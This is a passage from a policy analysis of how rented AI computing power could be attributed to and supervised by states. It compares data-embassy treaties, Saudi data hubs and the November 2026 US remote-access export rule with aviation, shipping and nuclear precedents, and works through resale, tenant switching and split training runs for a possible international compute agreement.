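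The plan treats sovereignty "like a flag that travels with a workload", in the words of Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*. Unlike a ship's flag, which is valid in every ocean, this one would work only in countries that had agreed to recognise it. If private tenants could use the system too, some would look for a flag state with lenient rules, as shipowners do.

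An earlier agreement involving G42 does cover AI computing, but it benefits the supplier state, the US. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership in April 2024, based on what the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The embassy presents the agreement as one of several commitments that give US regulators confidence in how American technology is used in the UAE. It therefore resembles Australia's conditions on uranium more than Luxembourg's promise not to enter a server room.

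The two approaches could merge, with the United States as both the supplier state and the guest country. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that the Saudi law could let the United States control computing power in data embassies there to keep it from reaching China.

### Immunity and the duty to supervise

Immunity stops the host state from acting, but it does not require another state to supervise instead. By contrast, when a State of Registry gives up crew licensing under Article 83 bis, the State of the Operator must take it over. Luxembourg gave up its power to search Estonia's servers, but Estonia did not promise anyone that it would inspect them. Article 7 of their agreement limits how Estonia may use the premises, but Luxembourg cannot enter to check that Estonia complies.

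This gap does little harm in Betzdorf, because Estonia has good reason to protect its own land register and a mistake would mainly hurt Estonians. The gap matters more for a large training run that endangers other countries, because the state that benefits from the run may have little interest in stopping it.

Of these arrangements, extended hubs come closest to transferring oversight. The guest country would have to ensure that its operators complied with the law, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). Pinsent Masons describes this as a guarantee that also covers international best practice in data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services. A treaty between the two governments could make that guarantee binding and add limits on training runs. However, neither firm describes anything that would relieve Saudi Arabia of its own responsibility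 towards other states.

Virtual hubs appear to give the foreign state a stronger role. According to Al Tamimi's summary, its authorities exercise "appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over customer content. But Clyde & Co notes that a virtual hub does not necessarily need a bilateral agreement. Saudi Arabia can offer Kenya jurisdiction over a Kenyan customer's data, but a Saudi statute cannot oblige Kenya to use it. If Kenya did nothing, it would be hard to hold it responsible for a duty it had never accepted.

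### Third states and public records

A treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg does not bind other countries such as France, and data embassies have no equivalent of the rule that makes all parties to Article 83 bis recognise each other's transfers. So far this has mattered little, because servers stay in one place, while aircraft land in other countries, where inspectors may question their papers.

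A compute treaty could make host states responsible for their data centres. If Saudi Arabia then agreed with a guest country to leave oversight of a hub to that country, the treaty's other parties could still hold Saudi Arabia responsible for an illegal training run there.

Neither Luxembourg agreement has a clause on registration. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, but this can take years. In March 2020, Estonia registered another 2017 treaty with Luxembourg, on renewable energy, 23 months after it took effect (United Nations, *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, 2017). Registration also makes public only the text of a treaty. The Estonian hosting agreement does not list any servers, and the two governments put the details of the tenancy in a separate lease. By contrast, anyone can look up a particular aircraft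 on ICAO's website. If a virtual hub had no treaty, there would be nothing to register, and other states would have to rely on Saudi Arabia to publish its approvals.

### A sealed site in State C

In the standard rental, a State B company rents out chips in State C to the local subsidiary of a State D company. The Luxembourg treaties would not cover these chips, because those treaties protect only equipment and data that belong to a government. The table covers cases where State C has extended the same protection to State B's companies or has adopted one of the Saudi models instead. For the virtual hub, the State B company would first need a subsidiary in State C.

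| Arrangement | Whose law covers the tenant's data | Who has a duty to supervise the tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inviolable premises under State B's protection | Still C's, but C cannot enter to enforce it | Nobody, unless the treaty adds a duty |
| Extended hub with State B as guest country | B's | B, through its guarantee for the operator |
| Virtual hub, subsidiary signs | Probably C's, because the customer is a local company | C |
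| Virtual hub, parent signs | D's, if C has approved D | D, but only if it has agreed |

Under the virtual hub, the tenant's corporate group can again influence the result by choosing which of its companies signs. If State C had approved Singapore, signing through a Singapore subsidiary like ByteDance's could bring the data under Singapore's law.

Inviolable premises would be the worst outcome for a treaty that limits training runs. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors at the site, but State C could not let them in without State B's consent. If State C suspected a breach, it could ask for arbitration. Under the Estonian treaty's timetable, however, State B could delay for three months by not appointing its arbitrator, and the 90-day rental would be over by the time State C could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

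State C could also give notice to end the agreement, but the 24-month notice period is long enough for eight such rentals. A compute treaty would therefore need to require host states to keep a right of entry for inspectors in any hosting agreement they sign. The treaty could still protect stored records such as Estonia's land register, because inspectors can count chips and measure their power use without reading the records.

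## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, made a rule on who may rent advanced chips abroad. The rule sets conditions on data centres in other countries without those countries' agreement, whereas Estonia's servers in Luxembourg are immune from search because Luxembourg agreed to it. The rule is a working example of attribution because its main test is where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

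BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", following a recent executive order. Its "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips, and it does not concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

### How a rental became a matter for export law

BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a licence. The United States had already begun to narrow this gap with a January rule on chip exports to China, which included a condition that the recipient screen remote users (Federal Register,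 2026).

The November rule still regulates chips, not rental contracts. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, send it on to another country or transfer it within a country if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. US export law counts a change in an item's use as a transfer, so an operator can need a licence to change the use of chips that have been in the same rack for two years. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions.

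The customers are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The data centre can be anywhere. BIS decides on applications case by case.

### The threshold in chips

Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The other values in the table follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

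| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold | Example | Multiple of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 6,000 in the standard rental | 8 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,304 for ByteDance in Norway | 7 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 6,000 for Tencent in Indonesia | 30 |

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect whether it crosses the threshold. A Chinese tenant renting 700 H100s for a year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one renting 6,000 for a month uses only 4.3 million and exceeds it.

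The threshold would also be too high for a treaty like the MIRI draft. In about 31 days, 758 H100s running at half their peak speed would exceed the draft's compute limit for a training run.

The rule's effect depends heavily on whether BIS adds customers together. The explanation published with the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each would all be below the threshold if it applied to each customer, but together they would be nine times over it if it applied to the data centre's Chinese customers as a group. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

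### What counts, and what is exempt

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Splitting a rental between buildings therefore does not necessarily keep it below the threshold. If two sites each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese tenant, the rental exceeds the limit only if the sites are linked.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator imports chips for a Norwegian university and two years later rents them to ByteDance, it needs a licence at that point. A company that had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter would also need a licence to rent them to ByteDance.

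US export law often exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. The new rule has no such exemption, so controlled chips remain controlled after a manufacturer in another country builds them into servers. Nuclear accounting also keeps conditions on material after it is mixed with other material, but it applies them in proportion to the share of the mixture that carried them.

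Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty is losing access to new chips. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to expand, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance could presumably use rented chips without a licence to recommend TikTok videos, but not to train a large language model. Whether a tenant needs a licence can therefore depend on what it runs, which is difficult for an operator of bare servers to police. The operator can probably tell training from inference, but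 that is not enough to identify exempt work, because recommender systems also need training.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. This applies regardless of who will rent the chips. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The exemption covers only the destination licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to rent 6,000 H100s to a Chinese tenant.

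### Attribution by ultimate parent

Under the rule, the supplier state's conditions still apply after the goods go abroad and pass to later holders, as they do with Australian uranium. Whether a rental needs consent depends on the ultimate parent, a test that neither aviation nor shipping uses.

Under the US test, ByteDance would gain nothing by signing through Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. or staffing an office in Singapore. It would have to move the whole group's headquarters, which costs far more than choosing a different subsidiary. Of the five attribution rules applied to the Glomfjord chips, the US test is the hardest for a tenant to manipulate.

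It is also the hardest to check. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A cloud company cannot compel a customer's parent in another country to disclose its records, and the parent's home government has little reason to help. Even with full records, a joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one may have no single ultimate parent.

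The rule attributes compute to a state only to decide whether a rental needs US consent. In terms of the two ledgers, it is a supplier's condition that depends on who the tenant is. It does not oblige China to supervise ByteDance's training runs or add chip-hours to a Chinese total. Licence applications will give the US government some of the information a tenant ledger would need, but only about large rentals to companies from the listed countries, and only if the operators apply.

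### The standard rental under the rule

Let State A be the United States, and suppose that chip exports to State C did not already require a licence. The table shows when the cloud operator from State B would need a licence to rent 6,000 of its 10,000 H100s to the State D company's subsidiary.

| Situation | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| State D is China, and the tenant trains a language model | Yes, for the rental |
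| State D is China, and the tenant only recommends products in an online shop | No |
| State D is not on the list, and State C is Malaysia | Yes, to bring the chips in, unless the operator or its ultimate parent is American |
| State D is not on the list, and State C is not one of the five countries | No |

Both parts of the rule can apply to one deal. If Nscale, a British company, brings new GB300s into Indonesia for Tencent, it will apparently need permission because of the destination as well as the tenant.

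A 90-day rental to a Chinese tenant could finish before the February deadline if it began just before the rule took effect. The delay is reasonable for companies whose contracts were legal when signed, but a treaty that limited training runs could not allow such a delay, because a tenant of this size can break the limit within days.

### The case for the rule

The US government argues that a ban on shipping chips to a company achieves little if the company can still use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule's explanation lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as the dangers. The argument is strong on its own terms, because training a model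 in Norway can benefit a Chinese company as much as training it in China.

BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that this was unprecedented for a BIS rule.

The licence requirement for five countries has a different justification, smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the ratio of power to chips planned for Nscale's Texas site, that would be roughly 670,000 chips. Even if the true figure is half that, physical diversion is a large problem. But smuggling is a stronger reason to tighten control of shipments than to control rentals, and a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

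Something like this may already be happening. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a business called GPU Mart attributes a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300 chips to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate demand, but chips are harder to supervise once they leave a known data centre for an unknown buyer.

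SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China and continue to serve users from data centres abroad. The rule covers running models as well as training them, so the developers would need licences to serve users this way unless they stayed below the threshold.

### Malaysia between two investors

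China objected to the rule at once. Its foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

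The complaint about jurisdiction has some basis. When a British company rents out servers in Norway to a Singapore company, the United States cannot claim jurisdiction through territory or the nationality of any party. It relies on the origin of the technology, and its regulations cover even chips made abroad with American technology. It could also argue that China's use of the chips would have substantial effects in the United States, since the territorial principle allows jurisdiction based on such effects, but the harm from one training run is difficult to show in advance.

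Host states have more immediate concerns. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. A property consultant in the state of Johor told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. A former project manager expected that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-east Asia might never be built. He gave no data, but said that operators often reserve electricity long before they have customers, so some of that capacity was speculative anyway.

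Malaysia's first response was to cooperate. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affected services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

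On 24 November the United States went further and blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

By December the minister was saying that Malaysia could not enforce the controls because it did not know who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States to "give us a list". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that such a list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, so its government knows where the data centres are, but it does not know which chips they contain.

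Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the country would accept US conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions stop Chinese or other firms from investing. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as partial acceptance of the rule. However, Anwar was talking about where companies may sell chips they make in Malaysia, while the rule governs who may import and rent advanced chips. His answer leaves open whether Malaysia would help to keep Chinese tenants out of its data centres.

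Five days later he said that negotiations were continuing and that he and Singapore's prime minister had begun working on a common position among South-east Asian countries, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Conditions that other states have not accepted

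Countries that buy Australian uranium have agreed by treaty to Australia's conditions and to the reporting that supports them. Malaysia has made no such promise to the United States about chips. It has no importer list because no agreement required either government to create one.

The US rule relies on pressure on host states rather than agreement with them. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. These threats can make a host state cooperate, but they also give it a reason not to look closely at its own data centres, because a government that discovered a forbidden rental and failed to stop it would be worse off than one that never knew.

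Third states need not recognise the American decision, although they must recognise a ship's flag or a transfer notified under Article 83 bis. If BIS refuses a licence for a rental in Norway, the refusal does not make the rental illegal under Norwegian law, and a Norwegian court need not treat the tenant as Chinese. China could make its own rule and attribute the same chips differently. Shipping and aviation have bodies that can hear such disputes, but a company that disagrees with BIS must go to BIS or an American court.

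The United States can also easily reverse the rule. The rule itself formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the previous administration issued in January 2025 but nobody ever enforced. If a host state built its own supervision around American conditions, those conditions could disappear after the next election. By contrast, Australia's main conditions on uranium in Europe continue to apply after the agreement that created them ends.

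Unilateral rules do take effect faster than treaties. Article 83 bis took 17 years to come into force, and the US rule took three days. The US rule could also lead to a more durable arrangement. If the United States gave Malaysia the list and Malaysia reported back on where the chips were, the two governments would be exchanging much the same information as Australia and its uranium customers do, though neither would have promised to continue.

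## How the models handle resale, fast switching and split training runs

An agreement on compute must settle who supervises the compute, which state's total it counts towards and who must consent to a change in its use. Each existing arrangement settles only some of these questions.

| Model | Fact that fixes attribution | What states or companies can transfer | Who keeps the record | Who checks it | Question it answers |
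| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leased aircraft | Registration, or the operator's principal place of business after a transfer | Oversight duties | Both states, on ICAO's website | Both aviation authorities, and inspectors at foreign airports | Supervision |
| Ships | Flag | The flag and all its duties, during a bareboat charter | Flag state's registry | Flag state, and port states when the ship calls | Supervision |
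| Nuclear material | Supplier's conditions on a quantity | Obligations, between equal quantities | Plant operators and national authorities | Supplier state, from reports | Consent |
| Digital embassies | Hosting agreement or host state's statute | Authority over premises or data | The governments concerned | The two governments, if anyone | Supervision, in part |
| US remote-access rule | Headquarters of the tenant's ultimate parent | Nothing | Cloud operators and exporters | BIS | Consent |

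None of these models counts what a state uses against a budget. Shipping comes closest, because the 1986 registration convention measured states by tonnage, but tonnage shows how much shipping a state has registered, regardless of who uses it. An agreement that gave each state a compute budget would have to invent a way to count use against it.

The standard rental has one contract, one tenant and one site, which makes every model look easier to apply than it would be in practice. Each case below changes one of these. If H100s run at half their peak speed, as assumed earlier, a training run reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations after about 562,000 chip-hours.

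### Two resales before the tenant

Suppose the State B cloud operator rents the 6,000 chips to an intermediary in State E, which rents them all to a second intermediary in State F. The second intermediary rents 5,000 of them to the State D company's subsidiary. It finds no customer for the other 1,000, which sit idle for the 90 days.

| Seller | Customer | Chip-hours sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud operator | Intermediary in State E | 12.96 million |
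| Intermediary in State E | Intermediary in State F | 12.96 million |
| Intermediary in State F | State D company's subsidiary | 10.80 million |
| Total of the three reports | | 36.72 million |

The chips can provide only 12.96 million chip-hours, so adding up the sellers' reports would overstate the total almost threefold. Attributing chip-hours only to the final tenant would leave 2.16 million of them on no account, and a seller could then hide a real customer by describing that customer's chips as unsold.

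One possible fix, based on nuclear accounting, is to have both the buyer and the seller report each resale and to reduce the reseller's charge by the amount it passed on. State E would then have nothing on its account, State F would have 2.16 million chip-hours and State D would have 10.80 million.

State C would report the site's total no matter how often access to the chips was resold. The aviation model would treat the intermediaries like leasing companies because they never decide what runs, so the tenant would still be the operator. The supplier accounts would not change, since no chips would have moved. In a Saudi-style virtual hub, however, the foreign law that applies might be State E's, because the intermediary is the hub's direct customer.

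An inspector in State C could count the chips, read the operator's contract with the State E company and probably see from the power draw that about a sixth of the chips were idle. Nothing at the site would have to mention State D. To learn more, the inspector would need records in States E and F.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that hardware sales already have this problem. Under US law, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what happens to chips after a distributor resells them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The law still applies to foreign resellers, but tracing the chips through their records may be impractical without help from their governments.

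A compute agreement could bar the cloud operator from issuing access credentials until someone has named the final tenant and its ultimate parent. The operator could then check the names against company registers and sanctions lists. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective. The checks can screen tenants before a sale but cannot show who is using the chips a month later.

### Five tenants in one day

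Now suppose that the same 6,000 chips serve tenants from five states in turn, with an hour lost to changeovers.

| Tenant's state | Hours | Chip-hours | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 9 | 54,000 | 9.6 × 10²² |
| E | 6 | 36,000 | 6.4 × 10²² |
| F | 4 | 24,000 | 4.3 × 10²² |
| G | 3 | 18,000 | 3.2 × 10²² |
| H | 1 | 6,000 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| No tenant | 1 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 144,000 | 2.5 × 10²³ |

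A report based on one reading a day would assign all 144,000 chip-hours to whichever tenant had the chips at the time of the reading. If that was State H's tenant, State H's account would show 24 times its actual use and the other four states' accounts would show none. If each of the five states instead reported a full day for every chip its tenant had used, the total would be 720,000 chip-hours, five times what the chips can provide. Hourly records avoid both errors. State C would report all the entries and keep the idle hour on its own account.

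No tenant comes near the MIRI ceiling in a day, although even the one-hour job is large enough for the draft's inspectors to monitor. But a tenant can save a partly trained model and continue the next day. At nine hours a day, the tenant from State D would pass the ceiling on the 11th day, so the record has to add up each tenant's use over time.

Transferring oversight or changing the chips' registration five times a day would be absurd. The dual oversight that South American states use for short-term interchange fits better, because State C would stay responsible throughout. The US threshold depends on speed, not duration, so a Chinese tenant could apparently trigger it by using all 6,000 chips for a single hour. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the compute that serves customers from the listed countries separate. This would simplify the accounts,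 but chips in one group could stand idle while customers in the other waited.

An inspector could confirm that the site provided no more than 144,000 chip-hours and could see the changeovers in the power data. The tenants' names would be harder to verify, because every total would still balance if the operator swapped the tenants from States D and H in its records.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that would make such a swap harder. The cloud operator would compile its bills, its logs of which chips were assigned to which customers and, where available, usage data such as power draw. It would check that each customer's jobs add up to the hours on its bill, then report the totals, with supporting records, to BIS or an auditor. An operator that falsified a name would have to do so consistently in all of those records. But Avellar and Grunewald suggest reports twice a year, and the tenant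 from State D could pass the ceiling many times over between reports.

### One training run in three countries

Suppose the State D company rents 2,000 chips in each of States C, E and F, from a different cloud operator in each state, and uses all 6,000 to train one model for 10 days. Slow connections between the sites would slow training in practice, but the example ignores this.

| Place | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of the MIRI ceiling |
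| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State C | 480,000 | 8.5 × 10²³ | 85% |
| State E | 480,000 | 8.5 × 10²³ | 85% |
| State F | 480,000 | 8.5 × 10²³ | 85% |
| Whole run | 1.44 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 256% |

Each host state would report 480,000 chip-hours. No chip-hours are counted twice as long as each state reports only what happened at its own site. If all three states reported the whole run, the total would be 4.32 million. If State F had not joined the agreement, its third would be missing.

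The bigger problem is that the three reports could be complete and accurate even if the run broke the limit. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector can check a run at one site without knowing which state is behind it, but when a run is split three ways, three inspectors could each approve their part of an illegal run.

State D is the only state connected to all three parts of the run, which is a reason to give its authorities a role. But State D may want the run to succeed, so an international body would have to combine the reports. The simplest method is probably to give every large training run a number, which the tenant must supply at each site before starting.

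A dishonest tenant could declare one split training run as three separate runs. Inspectors could look for data traffic between the sites, because chips that are training one model together must keep exchanging updates. Operators could also compare customers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend an information-sharing system like the one banks use to spot fraud, because a tenant that wants to avoid a limit can spread its work over several operators. The system would also have to track who owns each customer, or the tenant could sign with a different subsidiary in each country.

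The US rule adds "linked data centres" together, but this makes no difference in this example because 2,000 H100s at one site are already well above the threshold.

The inspectors would also have to agree on what to count, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the three-country run lasted only five days, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With the same share of repeated work, the tenant could declare 8.5 × 10²³ and appear to be within the limit. Inspectors could more easily check a count of all the operations performed, because they can estimate it from chip-hours and power use.

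Someone would then have to decide who was to blame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises this question about cloud operators and their customers, and suggests that reporting requirements could help to answer it. An operator or host government should usually notice a violation before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one would count against it. But in the split run, each operator saw only 480,000 chip-hours and may have had no reason to suspect a violation.

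### Shopping for a lenient state

How easily a company can choose its supervisor depends on what it would have to change. A shipowner needs only new papers, and a virtual hub's customer needs only to have a different subsidiary sign the contract. Under the aviation model, the tenant would have to move real managers, which a large AI company could afford to do for a big training run. Moving a headquarters to escape the US rule is so expensive that a tenant has more reason to look for an operator that asks few questions. Under the nuclear model, the tenant would have to find chips that come without the supplier's conditions.

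A state also needs something to gain from being lenient. Malaysia's investment figures suggest that a host state stands to gain much more from data centres than Liberia does from registration fees. If two neighbouring states each worry about losing tenants to the other, both may adopt weaker rules than either wanted.

Resale makes this easier because, under a rule based only on the operator's direct customer, a company can rent through an intermediary in a lenient state without moving anything. Splitting a training run also lets the company choose among several host states, and the total will be incomplete if even one of them files no report.

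### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, with the aim of putting lenient states at a disadvantage. Its auditors would check whether a state had adopted the international standards and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still supervise the companies.

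The proposal gives three examples of licences that states might have to require:

- one for developing and deploying models above a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ operations
- one for companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- one for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips, and for their operators

The first figure matches the MIRI draft's ceiling, but here a run above it needs a licence rather than being automatically illegal. A licensed data centre could not rent to an unlicensed AI company, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models, the most capable kind. Trager and colleagues thought these reports would help regulators notice when a company was splitting its training between providers.

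Certified states would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. In the strictest version, a state would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and governments would need to cooperate to avoid it, whereas they normally have to find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement.

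The proposal borrows from three existing systems. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation, and the US aviation authority can stop a country's airlines from flying to America if that country falls short. The IMO also audits states, and ships registered in a state that does badly may be delayed or detained in foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It checks both that the laws exist and that the controls work in practice.

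If State C is certified and lets its data centre rent to an unlicensed tenant, State C could lose its certificate. State A might then stop supplying it with chips, and other certified states would reject AI products made in State C. That would probably cost State C more than the rent is worth. Small states without expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would remove one excuse for poor supervision.

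Certification has another advantage in the split run, because certified states would accept a product only if every state in its AI supply chain was certified. If even a third of the model were trained in an uncertified State F, certified states would shut the product out of their markets, whatever the other two host states had reported.

### How far certification would work

Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that such systems work. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison shows how much certification contributed. Aircraft also improved enormously over the same period, and Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

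The pressure also depends on the target needing the market. A shadow tanker can avoid ports that might detain it, and Russian airlines could keep flying double-registered aircraft at home. If State D wants a model for its own army or consumers, closing foreign markets to the product will not stop the training run, though a ban on chip exports might. Even if State D needs those markets, customs officers cannot tell which model helped design a product, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods.

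They also acknowledge that powerful states disagree about AI more than about civil aviation, and that some might use inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets. Leaving supervision to national regulators reduces the risk of espionage, but State D would then supervise a company it wants to succeed. They add that if a state with a large market left the strict version of the system, others might follow until only a weaker agreement remained.

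The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which could be a large gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often do not publish the separate rules for those areas. State D could call a training run a defence project, which would put the same 6,000 chips outside the system without moving them.

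It is also unclear which state should license a tenant whose parent company is abroad. Trager and colleagues refer to the state with jurisdiction over a company, but in a cross-border rental that could be State C or State D.

By December 2026, governments had not created an IAIO, and the United States had instead set its own conditions on chip exports. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, apparently part of the repealed AI Diffusion Rule, would have required some approved companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips to another country. It would also have barred some of them from placing more than 25% of their computing power outside specified countries, with parents and subsidiaries counted together. This cap is a rare example of a limit on a total, but it would have applied to the chips a corporate group owned, regardless of who rented them.

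Researchers have worked on the checks that a certifying body would need. Avellar and Grunewald designed theirs for export controls but think the checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

### A combined design

The strongest design based on these models would divide the work among several states. It would start with location, as port state control does. State C would declare every large data centre on its territory, list the chips by serial number and admit international inspectors. No hosting agreement could override the inspectors' right of entry.

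The cloud operator would identify the final tenant and its ultimate parent before giving access. A ledger would then assign each chip-hour to one state, normally the ultimate parent's. Each large training run would have a number so that an international body could add up its parts. Hours without an identified user would stay on State C's account, which would give State C a reason to find out who its tenants are.

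For the standard rental, State C would account for all 21.6 million chip-hours at the site. It would attribute 12.96 million to State D and divide the other 8.64 million among the states of the operator's other customers. If the operator could identify customers for only 8 million of those, the remaining 640,000 would stay on State C's account, which is more than enough for a training run above the MIRI ceiling.

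State D could take over some supervision, but only for long, exclusive rentals of bare servers. A six-month minimum would exclude the standard rental and roughly match the aircraft leases for which states use Article 83 bis. If the State D company rented the 6,000 chips for a year, or 52.56 million chip-hours, the two states could register a public agreement under which State D examined the parent's managers, staff and training plans. State C would still inspect the hardware and would have to stop any run that passed the limit. The treaty could allow such transfers only to states certified by an audit.

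State A's conditions would stay in a separate supplier ledger and add nothing to its total.

This design handles resale and fast switching reasonably well, and it at least makes split runs visible. It also creates a new incentive to cheat, because State C could use 1,000 chips itself for 90 days and charge the 2.16 million chip-hours to State D. If State D had to approve every entry, it could stop this, but it could also block correct charges. The treaty would probably have to let State D challenge entries afterward and let inspectors see enough of the operator's records to settle the dispute.

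Joint ventures without a single ultimate parent would also need a rule. Dividing the hours by ownership share would work for the totals, but one state would still have to lead supervision.

### The case for counting by location alone

A much simpler rule would make State C responsible for everything on its territory. State C would supervise the data centre and carry all 21.6 million chip-hours on its own account, whoever rented the chips.

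Resale and fast switching would then no longer affect the totals. The 6,000 chips could pass through two intermediaries or 20 without changing State C's figure. Recording five tenants a day takes at least 450 entries over 90 days, while a territorial account could require only one. Even the United States has trouble enforcing its present controls. Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the government has requested for BIS in 2027 would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. Most host states would have far fewer experts.

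Location is also cheaper to check than a customer's identity. Chips can answer signals from trusted servers nearby, and the delay before a chip's reply arrives limits how far it can be from the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Inspectors could also choose a random sample of chips by serial number and ask to receive them within a day or two.

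A territorial rule would also protect privacy better. Inspectors would need to know how many chips there were and how heavily they were used, but they would not need a customer list to calculate the agreement's totals. The combined design would collect information that rival governments and competitors would want to see, including which companies were training large models, where and for how long.

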